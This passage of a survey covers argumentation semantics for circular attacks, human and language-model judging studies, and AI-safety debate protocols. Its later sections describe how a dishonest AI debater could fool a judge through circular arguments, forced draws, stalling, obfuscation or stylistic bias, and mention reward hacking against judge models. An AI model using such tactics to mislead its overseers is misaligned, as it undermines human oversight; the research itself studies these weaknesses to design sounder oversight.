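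Another problem is that an attacker may be harmless only because the reasoner has not accepted some other argument. In an example that Blümel discusses, x attacks a and b, a attacks y, b attacks z, and y and z both attack x, which makes two cycles of three arguments that share x. If we accept only a, the cycle through b remains. No weakly admissible set of that cycle contains x, so {a} is weakly admissible, and by symmetry so is {b}. But accepting both a and b removes y and z, which leaves x with no attackers, and x then defeats a and b. A reasoner can therefore accept either a or b but not both, although neither attacks the other.

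The same example shows that weak admissibility lacks a unique cautious extension. A weakly admissible set E weakly defends further arguments if some weakly admissible set of the reduct contains them and no such set contains an argument that attacks them. A weakly complete extension is a weakly admissible set that contains everything it weakly defends, and a weakly grounded extension is a smallest weakly complete extension. Here {a} and {b} are both weakly grounded. Without odd cycles there is only one weakly grounded extension, which consists of the arguments that all preferred extensions share. For Tom's flat it is {d}. Ideal semantics rejects this set, but weak admissibility accepts it because c always has an attacker that the reasoner could accept, even if she hasn't decided which.

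Baumann and colleagues can reply that any more permissive conflict-free semantics would lose a useful property they call modularization. A semantics has this property if, whenever it allows E and also allows E′ in the reduct of E, it allows their union. Weak admissibility has it, so a reasoner can settle part of a dispute and then work on the rest. Suppose that a conflict-free semantics also has it and allows every weakly admissible set, and let E be any set the semantics allows. If E were not weakly admissible, some weakly admissible set in the reduct of E would attack E. The semantics would then have to allow the union of E and that set, which is not conflict-free. So it allows exactly the weakly admissible sets. This is a good argument that the definition isn't arbitrary, though someone who dislikes the result for d could still prefer a stricter semantics.

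In *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026) object that both weak and ordinary admissibility require one consistent position that can answer all serious attacks, even when the attacks contradict one another. In their example, Miss Scarlett says she was not at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard and Mr. Green say they saw her leave, but by different exits. Mrs. White says Mustard was with her elsewhere, and Professor Plum says Green was with him elsewhere, but these two alibis conflict. Scarlett can answer either accuser but can't use both alibis at once, so weak admissibility does not accept her claim. Andrews and colleagues object that no consistent accuser could make both accusations at once either.

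Their alternative is a game in which a proponent and an opponent take turns adding arguments to their positions. Each position must stay conflict-free. The opponent has to find an unanswered attack, the proponent has to answer everything the opponent has said, and a player who can't move loses. In the version called strong tenability, a position is acceptable if the proponent can always avoid losing. Scarlett's claim is acceptable because she can wait to see which accuser the opponent relies on.

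In the three-attackers example, strong tenability gives the same result as CF2. Someone who defends d loses to an opponent who plays a, since only c attacks a, and c conflicts with d. Someone who defends e can answer d with a, and the opponent, having played d, can't then use c against a. The consistency rule therefore lets the defender of e win by using a, even though someone defending a itself would lose.

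### The cost of recursion

To check whether a set is weakly admissible, a program may have to examine every set in its reduct, then every set in each of the smaller reducts, and so on. The nesting is never deeper than the number of arguments, and the program can reuse its memory, so it needs only polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time. Dvořák, Ulbricht and Woltran proved in *Recursion in Abstract Argumentation is Hard* (2021) that checking whether a set is weakly admissible and deciding whether a given argument belongs to any such set are both PSPACE-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

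Weak admissibility and strong tenability are both PSPACE-complete. Under the usual complexity assumptions, this makes weak admissibility harder to compute than semi-stable, stage or stage2 semantics, and much harder than CF2. Sustainable semantics is no harder than preferred semantics, because deleting self-attackers is easy. Weak admissibility is easier on graphs without odd cycles, where a program can decide acceptance using preferred semantics instead.

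### Arguments built from assumptions

Deleting a self-attacker can protect the claim that made it attack itself, as the elephant example showed. Blümel, König and Ulbricht, in *Weak Admissibility for ABA via Abstract Set-Attacks* (2024), found the same fault when they applied weak admissibility to assumption-based argumentation. Assumption-based argumentation uses a set of assumptions and rules for drawing conclusions from them. Each assumption has a contrary, and a set of assumptions attacks any assumption whose contrary it implies.

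Their example is a debate on climate change. One participant says that human emissions are changing the climate, and another says that numerous studies confirm it. A third has read on social media that everything on the internet is false. This claim attacks the studies because they are online, but it also attacks itself because it was posted online too.

The standard translation into an attack graph creates a separate argument for each conclusion. One of these arguments uses the distrust of the internet to conclude that the distrust is unjustified, so it attacks itself and every other argument that relies on the distrust. Under weak admissibility, this argument doesn't count because it attacks itself. No other attack on the distrust remains, so the distrust defeats the claim about climate change.

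Blümel and colleagues fix this by making the assumptions the nodes of the graph and letting several of them attack jointly. The distrust now attacks itself directly, so no set can contain it. The distrust and the studies still jointly attack the climate claim, but this no longer matters, because a joint attack counts only if a reasoner could accept all the attackers together. The reasoner therefore accepts both the studies and climate change.

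This form also handles Robert's elephant better. The two assumptions are that Robert is right this time (r) and that things have the colour they appear to have (v). Together they imply that the elephant is pink and hence that Robert is unreliable, so r and v jointly attack r. Nothing attacks v. If we accept r, v is still acceptable in the reduct and completes the attack on r, so {r} fails while {v} passes. The reasoner gives up the claim that the elephant looks pink, as Pollock recommended. The problem with the elephant therefore seems to come partly from representing each chain of reasoning as a single node.

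The fix works less well when assumptions can imply other assumptions. *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Berthold, Blümel and Rapberger, 2025) studies this more general case, where an acceptable set must contain every assumption it implies. Suppose that a and b together imply g, and g attacks itself. A reasoner can accept a or b but not both, because accepting both would commit her to g. Deleting g would remove this obstacle, so a self-attacking assumption can still affect which sets are acceptable. The full version of the paper proves that modularization still holds in this setting. However, Dung's Fundamental Lemma fails, and the usual kinds of extension are not all guaranteed to exist.

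### Accepting an argument while suspending judgement

Weak coherence, a 2026 proposal, lets a reasoner accept less than complete semantics requires, whereas the proposals above let her accept more than Dung's semantics allow. In *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*, Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026) argue that people often reject an argument because they doubt a premise, without having a counterargument.

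One of their examples concerns the owner of a violin:

- f: Clara says that Anne-Sophie owns the violin, because a newspaper quotes her saying so.
- g: Anne-Sophie owns the violin, because Clara says so.
- h: Hilary owns the violin, because Diego says so.

Here g and h attack each other, and f supports g because f's conclusion is g's premise. It seems reasonable to accept f and suspend judgement about the owner. Some semantics with a support relation don't allow this, because they require anyone who accepts f to also accept g.

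A weakly coherent extension is an admissible set that must contain an argument if it contains all the argument's premises, defends the argument, and includes nothing that disputes the inference. The set {f} contains g's premise but doesn't defend g against h, so it may leave g out. A weakly coherent extension may also leave out an unattacked argument whose premises it doesn't contain. For example, another speaker, Alex, says that the violin is a Stradivarius, and nobody contradicts this. A reasoner who suspects that Alex knows nothing about violins need not accept the claim.

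Weakly coherent extensions are admissible, so they don't discount self-defeating attackers, and none of them contains t in the self-attack example. Müller and colleagues also show that the largest weakly coherent extensions are exactly the preferred ones, so the extra freedom matters only to a reasoner who doesn't want to accept as much as possible.

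## How people and language models judge circular arguments

In the three-attackers example, three arguments that attack each other in a cycle all attack d, and d attacks e. CF2 accepts e, weak admissibility accepts d, and preferred semantics leaves both undecided. Each verdict suits some story with this structure, so examples alone may not settle which semantics is best, and another approach is to ask people how they judge such arguments.

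### Enzymes and encyclopaedias

*Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018) tested 130 undergraduates at the University of Luxembourg. Each student read a set of three to five arguments and marked each one "accept", "reject" or "undecided". Each set had one of three graphs: the chain from Ralph's Sunday, the graph from Tom's flat, or the three-attackers example.

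One set with the same graph as Tom's flat was about whether a specimen of amylase is an enzyme. According to a 1972 encyclopaedia, amylase is an enzyme, but according to a 2006 article, it is not. Two laboratories later corrected the article, but they disagreed about whether the enzyme is biologically active.

The students first answered alone, then discussed the arguments in groups of three to five and tried to agree, and finally answered alone again. Cramer and Guillaume analysed only the final answers. They included the discussion because people often do badly on logic puzzles when they work alone and better after talking them through.

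Cramer and Guillaume also ran two pilot tests to check that people saw the intended attacks. Rahwan and colleagues had used attacks meant to be one-way in an earlier study, but only 17% of the students and 44% of the argumentation experts in the pilot tests saw them that way. Most saw mutual attacks, which fits Bench-Capon's warning that arguments with incompatible conclusions naturally attack each other. Agreement with the intended attacks was higher for the sets that Cramer and Guillaume chose for the main experiment, at 77% for students and 87% for experts.

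Some semantics produce several extensions. To get a single prediction from them, the researchers assumed that people would accept an argument if every extension contains it, reject it if every extension attacks it, and otherwise leave it undecided.

All the semantics agree about Ralph's graph, and most students gave the predicted answers. On the graph from Tom's flat, preferred semantics and CF2 reject c and accept d, while grounded semantics leaves both undecided. Preferred semantics and CF2 correctly predicted every answer about c and d when the topic was scientific, and 97.5% when it was the precision of a calculation tool. They predicted only 67.5% for a set based on news reports, perhaps because one argument concluded that Donald Trump had shot a lion.

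Only 25 students judged the three-attackers example, and all of them saw a version on a scientific topic. Of their answers about d and e, 56% matched CF2, 12% matched grounded and preferred semantics, and 32% matched none of these. Since there were only three possible answers, the last group must have accepted d or rejected e, as weak admissibility recommends. Cramer and Guillaume suggest a simpler explanation: e relied on a 1962 encyclopaedia, and students may have thought it was out of date. Their next experiment supports this, because it used no old sources and only 3% of participants rejected e.

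### Islanders and buried treasure

For that experiment, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) wrote 60 arguments with 12 different graphs (*Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*). They set the arguments on a fictional island so that general knowledge could not interfere. Participants were looking for buried treasure with the help of islanders, some of whom were lying. In a typical argument, Hans says that Irina is not trustworthy and that there is treasure behind the bridge, so we should distrust Irina and dig behind the bridge. Every attack is an accusation that an islander is not trustworthy, as in the witness example.

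Sixty-one undergraduates, mostly in groups of three, went through the same three stages. Each judged six of the graphs, with a diagram of the attacks beside the text. The table gives the percentage of final answers that each semantics predicted; guessing would give about 33%. The figures for SCF2, a variant of CF2, come from *Comparing the cognitive plausibility of abstract argumentation semantics based on empirical studies* (Cramer, 2020).

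| | All 61 participants | 49 coherent participants | 27 coherent, non-grounded participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0 | 82.8 | 73.1 |
| Preferred | 68.4 | 75.2 | 73.7 |
| Semi-stable | 62.8 | 68.1 | 65.8 |
| Stage | 62.8 | 67.1 | 67.0 |
| Stage2 | 68.4 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| CF2 | 75.5 | 82.2 | 79.8 |
| SCF2 | 75.4 | – | 80.7 |

Participants count as coherent if they followed basic rules, such as rejecting any argument with an accepted attacker, in more than 80% of their answers. Participants count as non-grounded if they gave at least one coherent answer that differed from the grounded prediction.

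Overall, grounded semantics and CF2 predicted participants' judgments about equally well, but they fit different participants. Under grounded semantics, 48 of the 60 arguments are undecided, so anyone who marks an argument "undecided" whenever there is some doubt will match it closely. Twenty-two of the coherent participants seem to have done this. For the other 27, CF2 was a significantly better predictor than grounded, preferred, semi-stable, stage and stage2 semantics.

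Grounded semantics was bound to do worse for those 27, because Cramer and Guillaume selected them for departing from it, so the comparison among the other semantics is more informative. The instructions may also have encouraged caution, because they included an example in which two islanders accuse each other and told participants to mark both arguments "undecided". Every semantics in the study gives that answer, but participants may have learned from the example to use it whenever they saw a conflict.

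In the three-attackers example, 44% of participants accepted argument e and about half left it undecided. Among the non-grounded participants, 67% accepted it. Cramer and Guillaume think the harder task led more people to choose the cautious strategy than in 2018.

### Circles of three to six

Four of the graphs show whether the length of a cycle affects people's judgments. In each, islanders accuse one another in a circle, and two neighbours in the circle also accuse an outsider, as in the red car example. The outsider accuses someone else. The table shows the verdict on the outsider's argument.

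| Islanders in the circle | CF2 | Preferred, stage2 and SCF2 | Most non-grounded participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Four | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Five | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Six | undecided | rejected | rejected |

Most non-grounded participants' answers therefore depended on whether the circle was odd or even. This makes sense if they tried to sort the islanders into trustworthy and untrustworthy ones. In an even circle, trusting every second islander always means trusting one of the outsider's two accusers, but an odd circle can't be sorted this way.

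These results somewhat support Bench-Capon's view as a description of how people judge, but they come from very few people. In the circle of six, 60% of the non-grounded participants agreed with preferred semantics, stage2 and SCF2, and 33% agreed with CF2. Each participant saw only half of the graphs, and these percentages would fit a group of 15, with nine people in the first camp and five in the second.

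Participants' judgments on another graph clearly contradicted preferred semantics. Ron accuses Sarah, Sarah accuses Tom, and Tom accuses Ron, Sarah and Ursula. Ursula accuses Vincent. Tom can answer his only accuser, Sarah, by accusing her in return, but Sarah can't answer Ron without relying on Tom. Preferred, semi-stable, stage and stage2 semantics all accept Tom's argument, which defeats Ursula's, so they accept Vincent's too. Cramer reports that no participant accepted Vincent's argument; 72% left it undecided, as CF2 and SCF2 do, and 28% rejected it. It seems that people don't trust someone more for calling an accuser a liar, even when someone else also accuses that accuser.

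None of the graphs contains a self-attacking argument, so the experiments don't test whether SCF2 should delete such arguments. The graphs don't include the witness example either.

### From prediction to justification

Cramer and van der Torre think that these experiments cast some doubt on principles that only admissibility-based semantics satisfy, such as the requirement that a set defend its members. Their reasoning seems to have two premises:

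1. After discussion, people often make judgements that violate these principles.
2. What people judge rational after discussion is evidence of what is rational.

The experiments support the first premise, at least for stories about trustworthy sources. The second is harder to defend, because a group can still share a mistake even though discussion improves people's reasoning. The experiments also found two common strategies that give different answers, and the number of people who use each one doesn't show which is better.

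A semantics that predicts people's judgments well can still be a poor choice for a computer system. Cramer and Guillaume point out that when a system builds arguments from rules, CF2 can accept some claims without accepting what strictly follows from them. Few people would want a system to do this, even if most of them agreed with CF2 about the islanders.

The answers also contain less information than a set of extensions. In a cycle of three, CF2 has three extensions with one argument each, and preferred semantics has only the empty one. Both predict that people will mark all three arguments "undecided", so the answers can't show whether someone saw three possible positions or none. SCF2 also needs to be tested on new data because Cramer and van der Torre designed it partly in response to these results. Its lead of about one point over CF2 was not statistically significant.

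People's judgements matter more directly when a verdict has to persuade them. If most readers of a debate would leave a claim undecided, a rule that makes it the winner will need a good explanation.

### Chains of accusations for language models

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, gave language models puzzles like the ones about the islanders. For example, Alice says the train is late, and Bob says Alice is lying. The model has to decide whether to believe that the train is late, under the rule that it should believe witnesses unless someone testifies that they are lying. Steging and colleagues wanted every puzzle to have an unambiguous answer, and none of their graphs contains a cycle.

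The simplest puzzles are chains of up to 25 witnesses in which each witness accuses the one before, so the first witness's claim should be accepted if the number of witnesses is odd and rejected if it is even. Six of the seven models each answered between 54% and 77% of these puzzles correctly, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved all 75 it received. Most models did better on odd chains because they tended to accept the first claim. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, sided with Alice, the first witness, because nothing supported Bob's accusation against her, although the instructions didn't require any support.

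In the harder puzzles, several chains attacked the first claim. The right answer was "no" in about 91% of them, so always answering "no" would have scored about 91%. The best of the six models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 87%. Steging and colleagues then gave o1-preview 262 puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o had failed. o1-preview got 22 wrong, each time by accepting a claim it should have rejected.

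Shuffling the statements also changed the scores. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, GPT-4o rose from 24 to 32 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 49 to 32. GPT-4o seemed to work from top to bottom and assume that the first statement was true. All seven models date from 2024, and current models are much stronger, so these scores are weak evidence about them. But the habit of trusting the first statement would be especially harmful in a circular dispute, because a transcript has to put one argument first even though the circle has no starting point. A judge with this habit may settle an even cycle in the first speaker's favour only because that speaker went first.

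In *Argumentation Computation with Large Language Models*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested a more direct skill, finding the extensions of a given graph. They prompted models and also trained them on examples that explain the algorithms. Their random graphs include cycles, but they don't report separate results for the graphs that have them. A good overall score could therefore hide failures on cycles if many of the arguments are easy to settle without resolving a cycle.

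### Ranking the arguments in a debate

A judge of a real debate has to work out the attacks from what people say. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. The models read the arguments in a debate as a numbered list and ranked them by strength. The researchers compared these rankings with those from QuAD, a gradual semantics that uses support as well as attack. They gave every argument a starting score of 0.5, which supporters raise and attackers lower. Stronger supporters and attackers have more effect.

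The debates came from an online encyclopaedia of pro and con arguments and from the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*. The table shows the average rank correlation between the models' rankings and QuAD's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| | Arguments | Simple instructions | Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia debates | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 |
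| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

GPT-4o came closest to QuAD across all the encyclopaedia debates, with a correlation of 0.54. Agreement was lower for longer debates and when Sanayei and colleagues disrupted the order of the discussion. The models' rankings showed biases related to argument length and position, which better instructions reduced but did not remove.

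Low agreement with QuAD doesn't always mean a model is wrong. QuAD uses only the graph and treats all arguments as equally good at the start, while a model also reads their content and may have a good reason to rank one lower. QuAD is also defined only for graphs without cycles, and the comparison included no circular debates.

### Human and AI judges of AI debates

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied whether judges can correct their mistakes through debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft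 never existed.

Reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Judges who read a debate also did better on related questions that the debaters hadn't discussed, but the increase from 50.6% to 58.4% was not significant.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Without an assigned prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The paper's title is accurate about improvement but could mislead readers about who judged better. These two models were more accurate than the human judges before and after the debates, and they had less room to improve.

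Carro and colleagues also combined the opinions of several judges. Weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method significantly helped groups of AI judges. When similar AI judges deliberated, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how much presentation can sway a verdict. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length, fallacies or an early piece of information that might influence later judgements. The evidence in each story stayed the same, although the longer speeches included an extra supporting reason.

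Among 369 human judges, these changes shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own. One of the fallacies was begging the question, where an argument assumes its own conclusion. This is circular justification, not a cycle of attacks, and the study didn't measure its effect separately from that of the other fallacies.

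Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it. Without this selection, the average effect of such techniques may be smaller. But a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked on its judges, so the selected debates may be a fair model of the risk from such a debater.

Neither study mapped the attacks in its debates, so the results don't show how judges handle cycles. But both made judges choose a side, whereas participants in the island experiment could answer "undecided" and often did. If two debaters can each answer the other's arguments, a judge who can't answer "undecided" has to break the tie somehow, and may do so based on style.

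## How AI debate protocols limit circular argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to check directly. Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, up to a fixed limit. A human judge, who doesn't need to know the answer in advance, then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when the opponent knows as much as the liar.

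In research from 2025 and 2026, the judge is sometimes a person and often another language model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, paired strong debaters with weaker judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6 debaters with an Opus 4.5 judge, on problems in code, logic and maths. Debate worked better than having a single AI adviser argue for one answer, but only if the judge was capable enough. In the experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a judge model's verdicts supplied the training reward on maths problems with known answers. When a single model trained against this judge, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy soon peaked, then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem.

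The verdict in such experiments is a judge's opinion of the exchange, not a calculation from an attack graph. The outcome of a circular dispute therefore depends on the judge and on the rules about who may say what, and when.

### Why a move limit is not enough

Every debate has to stop somewhere, so a limit on the number of moves might seem to take care of circles. Consider the two arguments about Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose that a repeated rebuttal counts as a new move, that a move stands if nobody answers it, and that the limit is four moves:

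1. The first speaker says that Nixon was a pacifist, because he was a Quaker.
2. The second speaker says that he was not, because he was a Republican. This attacks move 1.
3. The first speaker repeats the Quaker argument, which attacks move 2.
4. The second speaker repeats the Republican argument, which attacks move 3.

Nothing attacks move 4, so it is in. That makes move 3 out, move 2 in and move 1 out, so the second speaker wins. With a limit of five moves, the first speaker would repeat the Quaker argument once more and win. An odd limit always favours the first speaker and an even limit the second.

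The grounded extension of the original graph is empty. Counting each repetition as a new argument unrolls the cycle into a chain whose last argument is unattacked, which breaks the tie without adding any information about Nixon.

If the judge treats a repeated argument as the same argument, the debate is a tie again, but a debater can make the repetition hard to spot by rewording the argument. Ending the debate at random doesn't help much either. If the debate ends after each move with probability p, the first speaker has the last word with probability 1/(2 − p). For p = 0.1 this is about 53%, so which debater wins is close to a coin toss.

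If the dishonest debater runs out of convincing replies before the limit, the honest debater gets the last word, so having a last word does no harm. But in a circle of attacks, neither debater runs out of convincing replies.

### Making bad rebuttals expensive

Demski (2020), in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, tried to remove the incentive to keep rebutting. His judge assesses each statement in turn. A speaker gains 1 point for apparently defeating the previous statement, and the opponent loses 2. Anyone may concede instead of replying, without losing more points.

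The reason for the larger penalty is the chance of getting the last word. Suppose that a debater has only a dishonest rebuttal left, that the debate ends straight after it with probability p, and that the opponent will otherwise defeat it. Compared with conceding, the rebuttal is worth on average:

- 1 − (1 − p) = p, if the penalty for defeat is 1 point
- 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, if the penalty is 2 points

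Trying is always the better choice under the smaller penalty, but under the larger one, conceding is better unless the debate is more likely than not to end immediately.

But the penalty also deters honest rebuttals. If a liar can always find another convincing reply, an honest opponent may do better to concede at the start, and then the lie stands. Rohin Shah argued in the comments that if every argument has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule based on the judge's opinions can make honesty the only stable strategy, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest players from dishonest ones. Demski admitted that he had not given much of an argument for his scoring, but he still hoped that honest rebuttals would be easier to find during training, even if dishonest ones always exist.

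### Arguing about one claim at a time

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, changed the structure of the debate instead. Working at OpenAI in late 2019, they had people debate physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. In their early free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions, and the two sides often just repeated their most compelling points in slightly different words. The researchers also worried that speaking first or last might be an advantage, so in their new rules both debaters move at the same time:

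1. Each debater supports their position with two to four short claims.
2. Each raises objections to the other's argument.
3. Each decides which of the objections to accept and which to challenge.
4. If someone has challenged an objection, the next round is about one such objection and the claim it targets.
5. When the debate reaches its depth limit, or no challenged objections remain, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

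In one example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one says eight. The next round is about whether there are five primes up to 10 or four, and the last is about whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or only one. A judge who can't follow the whole argument can still check that 7 is the only one.

This works because each round is about something smaller than the one before. But in the dispute about Nixon, the Quaker and Republican arguments are objections to each other, so the judge ends up comparing the same two arguments however many rounds the debaters play. The rules still improve on the simple move limit, because both debaters speak in the last round and neither wins merely by speaking after the other.

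Parity can still matter in another way, though. The debaters swap roles with each round of the circle, so the Quaker argument is the claim in one round and the objection in the next. If the judge tends to favour objections when in doubt, the winner again depends on the depth limit. A dishonest debater may also be able to steer the debate into the circle, because Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest side choose which objection to pursue, as a precaution.

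### Cross-examination

Narrowing the debate to one claim made it harder to expose a debater who switches between two meanings of a term. For example, a debater might argue that an iceberg's displacement increases when trapped air escapes, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater can use whichever meaning suits the step under attack, and the honest side has very little space to explain the switch.

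Cross-examination makes this harder. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy has no access to later moves, so it can't adjust its answer to them. The questioner can ask several times and show the judge the most useful answer. If the copies answer consistently, the questioner attacks whichever step fails under the meaning they give. If they don't, the questioner shows the judge the inconsistency. In theory, cross-examination enlarges the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, where checking a proposed solution may take exponential time.

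How much this helps with circular attacks depends on the length of the circle. If witness A calls B unreliable, B calls C unreliable, and C calls A unreliable, a speaker who relies on A can answer C's accusation only by citing B, whom A has discredited. Asking the speaker whether B is reliable exposes the contradiction.

With four witnesses, one speaker can rely on A and C throughout and the other on B and D, and both can answer every question in cross-examination consistently. The same is true of the two arguments about Nixon. Consistency checks can therefore defeat someone who argues around an odd cycle, but they can't decide between the two sides of an even cycle.

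### Circles of support

The circles discussed so far consist of attacks, but debaters can also argue in a circle of support, where each claim is a reason to accept the next and nothing outside the circle supports any of them.

Commenters on *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) discussed this problem in 2020. Hubinger's proposal trains one model to predict what a person will conclude about a question, and another to supply arguments that move the person as far as possible from that prediction. The process repeats until the predictions stop changing.

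Hubinger argued that a person who can add only two numbers at a time could use this method to find the sum of a long list. The person accepts a total if it equals the sum of the model's predictions for the two halves of the list. The prediction for each half depends on predictions for smaller halves in the same way, down to single numbers, which the person can check.

A commenter replied that this works only because every claim rests on smaller ones. Without that guarantee, a model could justify "8 − 5 = 2" by saying that 2 + 5 = 8, and "2 + 5 = 8" by saying that 8 − 5 = 2. Each step is valid even though both claims are false. With longer equations, a person might be able to check the steps but not the claims.

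This cannot happen if the claims form a directed acyclic graph, in which following the reasons for a claim never leads back to it. Hubinger thought that a judge could in principle require this structure for any claim that a computer can settle. The commenter doubted that judges could enforce it in practice, because outside simple algorithmic problems it is often unclear which of two claims is simpler.

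The assumption would also stop circular attacks if it covered objections as well as reasons. Neither argument about Nixon is simpler than the other, so neither could serve as an objection in the next round. The debaters would have to discuss something more specific, such as how many Quakers of Nixon's generation were pacifists. That may be a more useful debate, but someone would have to enforce the order.

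One advantage of ordinary debate is that the judge sees the whole path from the original question to the latest claim, so the opponent can point out when it returns to an earlier claim. A circle longer than the transcript is harder to expose. The commenter hoped that such a circle would lead to a draw rather than a win for the circular debater, that short debates could settle most important questions, and that an honest debater could say early on that the time allowed was too short.

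### Paying to go deeper

Another suggestion in the same discussion was to penalize recursion by making debaters give up some of their score to have the next round be about a particular statement. A debater who repeatedly gives up score for rounds that settle nothing before the depth limit will lose.

The immediate objection was that the per-step penalty falls on the wrong debater. To show that an argument is circular, the honest debater has to trace it from claim to claim back to its starting point, and would be penalised for each step.

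The person who proposed the fee replied that the honest debater doesn't need to expose the circle, because the judge should not trust any claim unless both debaters agree on it. There are then two situations to consider:

- The dishonest debater disputes an honest claim that has a good argument behind it. The honest debater pays to recurse until the argument reaches something the judge can check, and wins.
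- The dishonest debater makes a claim that has only circular support. The honest debater gives a different answer and pays nothing. If the dishonest debater doesn't pay either, the judge has no reason to trust the claim. If the dishonest debater does pay, the argument never reaches anything the judge can check.

For example, suppose a win earns 10 points and each recursion deducts 1. An honest debater who wins with a three-step argument nets 7 points, while a circular debater who keeps going to a depth limit of six loses 6. With this penalty, an honest argument of more than ten steps isn't worth making, but a penalty close to zero would hardly deter anyone.

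The reply seems right when the honest side has a finite argument. When it doesn't, neither debater has a move worth making, so the debate is a draw. The proposer agreed and added that an endless argument would also draw with an unsupported answer. One participant had been more worried about endless arguments than about circles, since a debater could keep producing new reasons without repeating one.

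The fee does much less about circular attacks. If one reliable friend, Smith, says that it is raining and another, Jones, says that it is sunny, each debater can pay to establish that one of them really said so. Both arguments then end and both debaters have paid the same amount, but the two reports still conflict.

### Playing for a draw

Scoring circular disputes as draws gives a debater who expects to lose a reason to start one. Suppose that a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A debater with a 10% chance of winning expects a score of −0.8, so it does better by arguing in circles and taking a certain draw. The honest opponent, who expected 0.8, then gets 0, and training no longer rewards the better answer.

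Barnes and colleagues worry that a debater could force a draw, through circular argument or by other means. When human debaters tried to imitate cross-examination, they sometimes had to return to an earlier round and replay the debate from there. A debater who expected to lose could have stalled by doing this repeatedly, so the rules relied on debaters acting in good faith.

An argument that nobody understands can have the same effect. Barnes once played both sides in a debate about whether water squirts further from one of two pipes. As the dishonest debater, she used the Bernoulli principle to argue that it does. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong, because it would make a perpetual motion machine possible, but she couldn't find the flaw. Under the rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw, so confusion could lead to a win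 as well as a draw.

Penalising both sides for an inconclusive debate can discourage honest objections. In an example from Vojtech Kovarik, quoted by Demski, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise their chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but will keep quiet if both sides lose when the judge is confused.

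The alternative is to decide in advance which side loses an unresolved dispute. That side then has no reason to stall, but the other side does, unless the rules also make stalling difficult.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) places this burden on the debater who makes the argument. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she gets the direction right and loses points if she gets it wrong. The stakes rise with each round, and human judgement settles the last one.

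Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed this for arguments like the one about the pipes, where both sides may know there is a flaw but neither can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when both debaters can run a quick test that shows it isn't. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. In earlier versions of debate, Bob would have to pick a range that does, which may take far more computing power than he has.

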